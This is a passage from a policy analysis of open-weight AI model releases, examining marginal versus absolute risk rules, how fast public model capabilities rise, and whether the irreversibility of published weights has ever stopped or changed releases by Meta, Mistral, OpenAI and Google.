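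New rival models reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss, though gpt-oss itself did not change. A developer whose model is too far ahead of public models to pass a marginal test can therefore pass by waiting for competitors to catch up, but waiting would not help it pass an absolute test.

OpenAI concluded in the model card that on most tests another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. The clearest lead was in debugging experiments, the ability that mattered most in rating gpt-oss below High. The true lead may be smaller, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rivals or given them a browser. Still, the number of tests on which a model leads doesn't show how important each test is.

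### Eight small releases

Near the end of their paper, Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as differential harm. Otherwise, a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single release standing out.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose ability at some dangerous task runs on a scale where the best public model stands at 70 and serious danger begins at 100. Each new open model scores 4 points more than the one before. Every developer compares its model with the best public one, finds a gain of 4 and calls it marginal. After n releases, the public level is

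$$L_n = 70 + 4n$$

The seventh release brings it to 98 and the eighth to 102. A rule that allows any gain of up to 5 points passes all eight, while an absolute limit of 100 stops the eighth.

A stricter marginal rule only slows the rise in scores. If each release may add no more than 1 point, the thirty-first can still reach 101. Under a fixed baseline that allows no model to score more than 20 points above the original 70, the fifth release reaches the limit of 90 and the rule blocks the sixth.

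If eight companies each released a model that scored 4 points higher than the one before, each could truthfully say that it had added only 4 points, though the total gain would be 32. Measurement error makes the total gain easier to miss. Wallace and colleagues described the fine-tuned gpt-oss as "within noise or marginally above" the best open models on biology benchmarks. A test that cannot detect a 4-point gain would pass all eight releases, even though the difference between the eighth model and the one that preceded the first release would be easy to see.

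If all eight developers hosted their models, they could bring the public level back below 100 by restricting the newest ones, but with open weights the level stays at 102.

The example is simplified, because dangerous ability is not a single number and danger does not start at an exact point. Defences also change, as Kapoor and colleagues stress. An open model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less dangerous as people repair those flaws, so the risk from public models can fall even though their ability does not. That is a good reason to review where the danger line belongs from time to time, but it does not justify a rule that leaves the line out.

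### How fast the public level rises

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Its scores show how much the baseline moved around the release of gpt-oss and in the following months.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Epoch's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
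| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The first three ranges overlap, so their order is uncertain. Still, the scores fit OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not push open models forward in general. The index does not measure dangerous biology. From R1-0528 to Kimi K2.6, the public level rose by more than 9 points in under eleven months. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above the 147.3 of o3, the hosted model OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with.

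According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points. Because the lag is short and fairly steady, the capability of publicly available models rises about as fast as that of the best closed models. If developers of open models trained on questions similar to those in public benchmarks, their models may look better on the benchmarks than in real use, and the true lag would be longer.

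*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The best open model, GLM-5.2 of June 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, including one with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also could not tell whether a model that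 stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. None of the networks had active defenders.

These figures may slightly understate the open models' abilities, since AISI did not tune its set-up to bring out their best performance. They also don't show that open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models behind some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If open models do match them, the next step in the public baseline will be much larger than 4 points on any reasonable scale, and even a marginal rule might stop it, though small steps would be harder to stop.

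### When a rival publishes first

An absolute rule stops the eighth release in the example only if every developer follows it. If one company holds back its model at 102 and a rival publishes an equally capable one, attackers get the ability anyway, and the cautious company has given up the benefits of release.

OpenAI planned for a version of this problem in section 4.3 of its 2025 Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if:

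- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published the framework. The clause weakens an absolute rule, since OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's carelessness. But it does not change the definition of High, so the framework still does not judge a model only by what it adds to what is already public. A model that gives novices serious help compared with the tools of 2021 stays High even if many rivals publish similar ones.

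The clause is hard to apply to open weights. Suppose a rival publishes a High model whose refusals anyone can remove by fine-tuning. If OpenAI then published a High model with removable refusals, its safeguards would hardly be "more protective" than the rival's against an attacker who fine-tunes both. On a strict reading, OpenAI could respond by relaxing the filters on a hosted model, but it could publish the weights of a High model only if it had found a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. OpenAI did not discuss this case in the clause, and it did not need the clause to release gpt-oss, which it had rated below High.

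The framework also allows for marginal reasoning when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor the group considers is the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to this step, though it may have meant them to apply.

The argument that a rival will publish anyway is weaker before the rival has done so. If each of several companies expects another to go first, all of them may publish models that none would have published alone. Holding back also gives defenders more time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can use the strongest hosted systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. An open developer that delays a model above the line extends that window until another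 developer publishes an equivalent, which at the pace of 2025 and 2026 might take only a few months. That is long enough to fix many known software flaws, but probably too short to prepare for a new biological threat.

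## Has permanence ever stopped or changed a release?

An open developer can give defenders a few more months by holding back a dangerous model, if it is willing to do so. The fact that released weights can't be recalled could have made a developer willing in several ways. The developer might have acknowledged that fact, counted it as a drawback of releasing, changed what it did before release because of it, or decided what finding would lead it to keep the weights private.

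| | Did the developer name permanence? | Did it weigh permanence as a cost? | Did permanence change what it did before release? | Could it have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | No. Meta left it out of both the announcement and its paper's section on release. | No. Meta discussed misuse, but not its own inability to respond to it. | Not shown. Meta delayed one version for more testing, as a careful host might have done. | Not shown. Meta gave no test result that would have kept the weights private. |
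| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Half. Zuckerberg promised customers that nobody could take the model away. | No. He counted this only as a benefit. | Not shown. Meta's uplift studies used no maliciously fine-tuned copy. | Not shown. Zuckerberg said Meta might withhold some future model, but not what would make it do so. |
| Meta's Framework, February 2025 | No. Meta promised research on monitoring open models but never wrote that it could not recall them. | No. Meta applied the same three risk levels to hosted and open models. | Perhaps. Testers had to consider the planned form of release, but not fine-tuning by an attacker. | On paper, yes. A high rating meant "Do not release". |
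| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | No. Mistral left it out of the announcement and its company statement. | No. Mensch made application builders responsible for safety. | No. Mistral published the weights over BitTorrent, where it could not delete them. | No sign of it. Mensch later foresaw no capability that would make him withhold a model. |
| Mistral's later models, to October 2026 | Yes, for Large 4. Stock said nobody could contain access once the model was out. | Barely. He presented this mainly as protection for customers. | Perhaps. Mistral monitored a three-week preview of Large 4 before publishing it. | Not shown. Mistral had set the publication date before the preview began. |
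| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Yes. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it could not revoke access. | Partly. OpenAI gave more weight to added risk, but left permanence out of its launch posts. | Yes. OpenAI trained the model as an attacker would and tested the result. | Possibly. OpenAI had internal thresholds but did not publish them. |

"Not shown" means that the company published nothing that settles the question. It may have discussed permanence in private.

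Meta's Framework and OpenAI's gpt-oss release come closest to a real constraint on releases. The Framework includes a rule for refusing a release, but Meta never gave permanence as a reason to use it. OpenAI cited permanence and acted on it, but outsiders cannot tell which result would have led it to keep gpt-oss private.

### Google's first Gemma report

Meta and Mistral did not mention permanence when they released their 2023 models. Google did when it released a model of similar size a few months later, which counts against the argument that the 2023 models were too weak for permanence to be worth mentioning.

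Gemma came out in early 2024 in two sizes, the larger with 7 billion parameters. In *Gemma*, Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) wrote that their "emphasis on safety stems from the irreversible nature of this release". They added that there was not yet a good definition of the harms of open models or an agreed way to evaluate them.

Gemma's developers also weighed irreversibility against the benefits of release. They argued that publishing models drives science, but that a developer must balance this against giving people the tools to cause harm "now or in the future". They expected Gemma to have a negligible effect on overall risk because people could already use larger systems. OpenAI made the same marginal risk argument for gpt-oss in 2025.

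The testing they tied to irreversibility was more ordinary. Mesnard and colleagues described two difficulties with publishing weights. Google could not stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, whatever the terms of use said, and it could not filter the model's answers as it would behind an API. To make up for the missing filters, they:

- filtered the training data and measured its biases;
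- attacked the model internally to find its faults;
- ran standard safety benchmarks, which mostly measure toxic language, stereotypes and truthfulness;
- published a model card and a toolkit for developers.

Much of this followed Google's approach to Gemini, its family of hosted models, so it is weak evidence that permanence changed Google's conduct. None of it addressed malicious fine-tuning, which Google promised to research further. The benchmarks tested Gemma as Google released it.

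Google did not name a test result that would have stopped the release. It wrote only that, because of permanence, it "may explore" such steps as "extended testing, staggered releases or alternative access mechanisms" when models became more capable. That was still more specific than anything Meta or Mistral had offered by then.

By July 2026, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google was running the same safety evaluations on its open models as on Gemini. That is a respectable standard, but if the tests miss something, Google can't correct the copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded, as it can Gemini.

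### Weights that stayed private

Companies have kept many models to themselves, but this alone isn't evidence of caution, because a developer that publishes its weaker models and sells access to its best ones could be doing so only for revenue. Evidence of caution has to come from what the developer said at the time, or from a decision that went against its commercial interests.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the clearest case in which a developer gave permanence as a reason for withholding weights. But OpenAI also wanted revenue from its API, so it is unclear whether concern about permanence would have been enough to stop the release if publishing had been more profitable.

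Meta's delay of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 shows that unfinished safety work could hold up a Meta release, though Meta did not connect the delay to permanence. Revenue is a poor explanation for the delay, because Meta was giving the other sizes away.

Mistral gave commercial reasons for its closed models, and nothing suggests that it was hiding a safety reason. Among these decisions, the evidence that permanence was a motive is strongest for OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in July 2025, because Altman cited permanence at the time. But that delay lasted only about three weeks.

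### Meta's Muse models in 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 but, unlike with Llama, kept the weights private. Nine months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. A reader could easily infer from this that Meta had found Muse Spark too dangerous to release openly.

Meta's safety documents are consistent with that reading but don't confirm it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rated a later version, which uses several agents at once and reasons for longer, as moderate risk or lower "when deployed within Meta AI". Both conclusions cover only the hosted form, in which Meta controls the filters, and neither shows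 that Meta assessed an open release and rejected it.

The commercial explanation is at least as good. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Meta was offering a private preview of an API, which would let it compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Giving away the weights would have undercut that plan. Competition may have mattered too, because rivals can build on a published model. Weak performance is a poor explanation, since Meta was confident enough in Muse Spark to put it in its own assistant.

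Zuckerberg gave another reason in August, when he announced that Meta would return to open models now that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that built Muse, was "up and running", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Taken at face value, this means that Meta had paused open releases while it set up a new organisation.

#### Muse Glimmer

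On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics card. Zuckerberg released a 6,500-word essay the same day. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). On that view, permanence is itself a safeguard, because no company or government can take the model away from everyone else.

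Competition was prominent in his argument. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that American open models should be the best in the world, and that restricting foreign ones would not work. He also argued that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's lead. This reasoning counts against a staged release, which would delay full release to give defenders time to prepare.

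The essay also included one promise that could make Meta more likely to refuse a release. Axios reported that Meta's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. Because these directors do not run the AI division, they would have less reason than Meta's managers to defend a launch date, though the promise does not depend on whether Meta can recall a model.

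#### Muse Spark Open

Two months later, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and runs on two high-end desktop computers. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had given the model additional safety training "for that reason".

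Meta said plainly here that it had taken a measure before a release because the weights would be public. It did not say in the announcement whether the "considerations" included being unable to recall the model. Users can also undo the measure. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published the same day by PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning software project, describes support for fine-tuning the model and training it by reinforcement learning.

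Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which has a newer name than the April document. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". People will have had the weights for some time before outsiders read the full report.

Meta released the open model six months after the closed launch. Safety may have contributed to the delay, since Meta could have been waiting for the extra training. But Meta also seems to have been thinking about revenue. Under the licence, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before it offers the model to others through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. That term protects Meta's own sales of access and would have been just as useful in April.

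### OpenAI after gpt-oss

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to sort content according to a written policy. Anyone could already download gpt-oss, so this was a much smaller step than the original release. OpenAI kept its leading models closed. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) still listed them as closed in August 2026, along with those of Anthropic and Google.

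Safety could explain why OpenAI kept these models closed, because its own rules would have made it hard to publish a model it rated High. Revenue explains it equally well, since OpenAI sells access to them. OpenAI does not appear to have said since August 2025 that it decided against publishing a particular model because it could not take the weights back. Without such a statement, these models can't be counted as releases that permanence stopped.

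### What would prove a constraint

A model that its developer judged safe enough to host but not to release as open weights would be one kind of convincing evidence that permanence affected a release. If the developer published the assessment behind that judgement, revenue could not easily explain it, because the model would be the same either way. The reason for withholding the weights would have to be something the developer can do while hosting a model but not after publishing its weights.

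A published threshold that is stricter for open weights than for hosted models would also be good evidence, because the developer would have committed to it before knowing whether a particular release would be profitable. Outsiders could also check whether the developer followed it.

None of Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Google appears to have published either. OpenAI came near the first in the summer of 2025, when it hosted ChatGPT agent as a High model and published gpt-oss only after rating it below High. A reader could infer that OpenAI will host a High model but not publish one. However, OpenAI has not written down such a rule, and it never said that it had considered publishing the model behind ChatGPT agent.

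Meta came closer to the second in its April 2026 framework, which set the same thresholds for every form of release but added fine-tuning tests for open weights. Meta rates a model for a particular form of release, so one model can have two ratings.

Suppose a model solves 70% of the simple hacking challenges in its best category when Meta tests it for hosting, and 80% after Meta fine-tunes it as an attacker might. The limit is 75%. Meta could host the model with a moderate rating, but it would have to give the open version a provisional high rating and keep the weights private until it had run harder tests. Under the framework, a model could therefore be safe enough to host but not to release, though Meta has not announced one.

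Under the framework, Meta also gives models that it does not plan to publish some credit for their "narrower availability" when it checks whether safeguards will hold. For biology, Meta may require a model to refuse a larger share of dangerous requests if the form of release increases the risk. It does not say that it will raise the share for open weights, or by how much.

All of these rules respond to users' ability to change an open model. Meta applies the fine-tuning tests equally to a hosted model if customers can fine-tune it through an API, even though Meta could quickly shut that service down. If permanence were the concern, the two cases would need different treatment. In the same framework, Meta considers loss of control about as likely under any form of release. That may be right, but it covers only how often control fails, and a host has a better chance of regaining it.

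In early August 2026, the Trump administration told AI developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on two unnamed sources. If that policy holds, the government may test closed models, which their developers can still correct, more than open-weight models, which nobody can recall.
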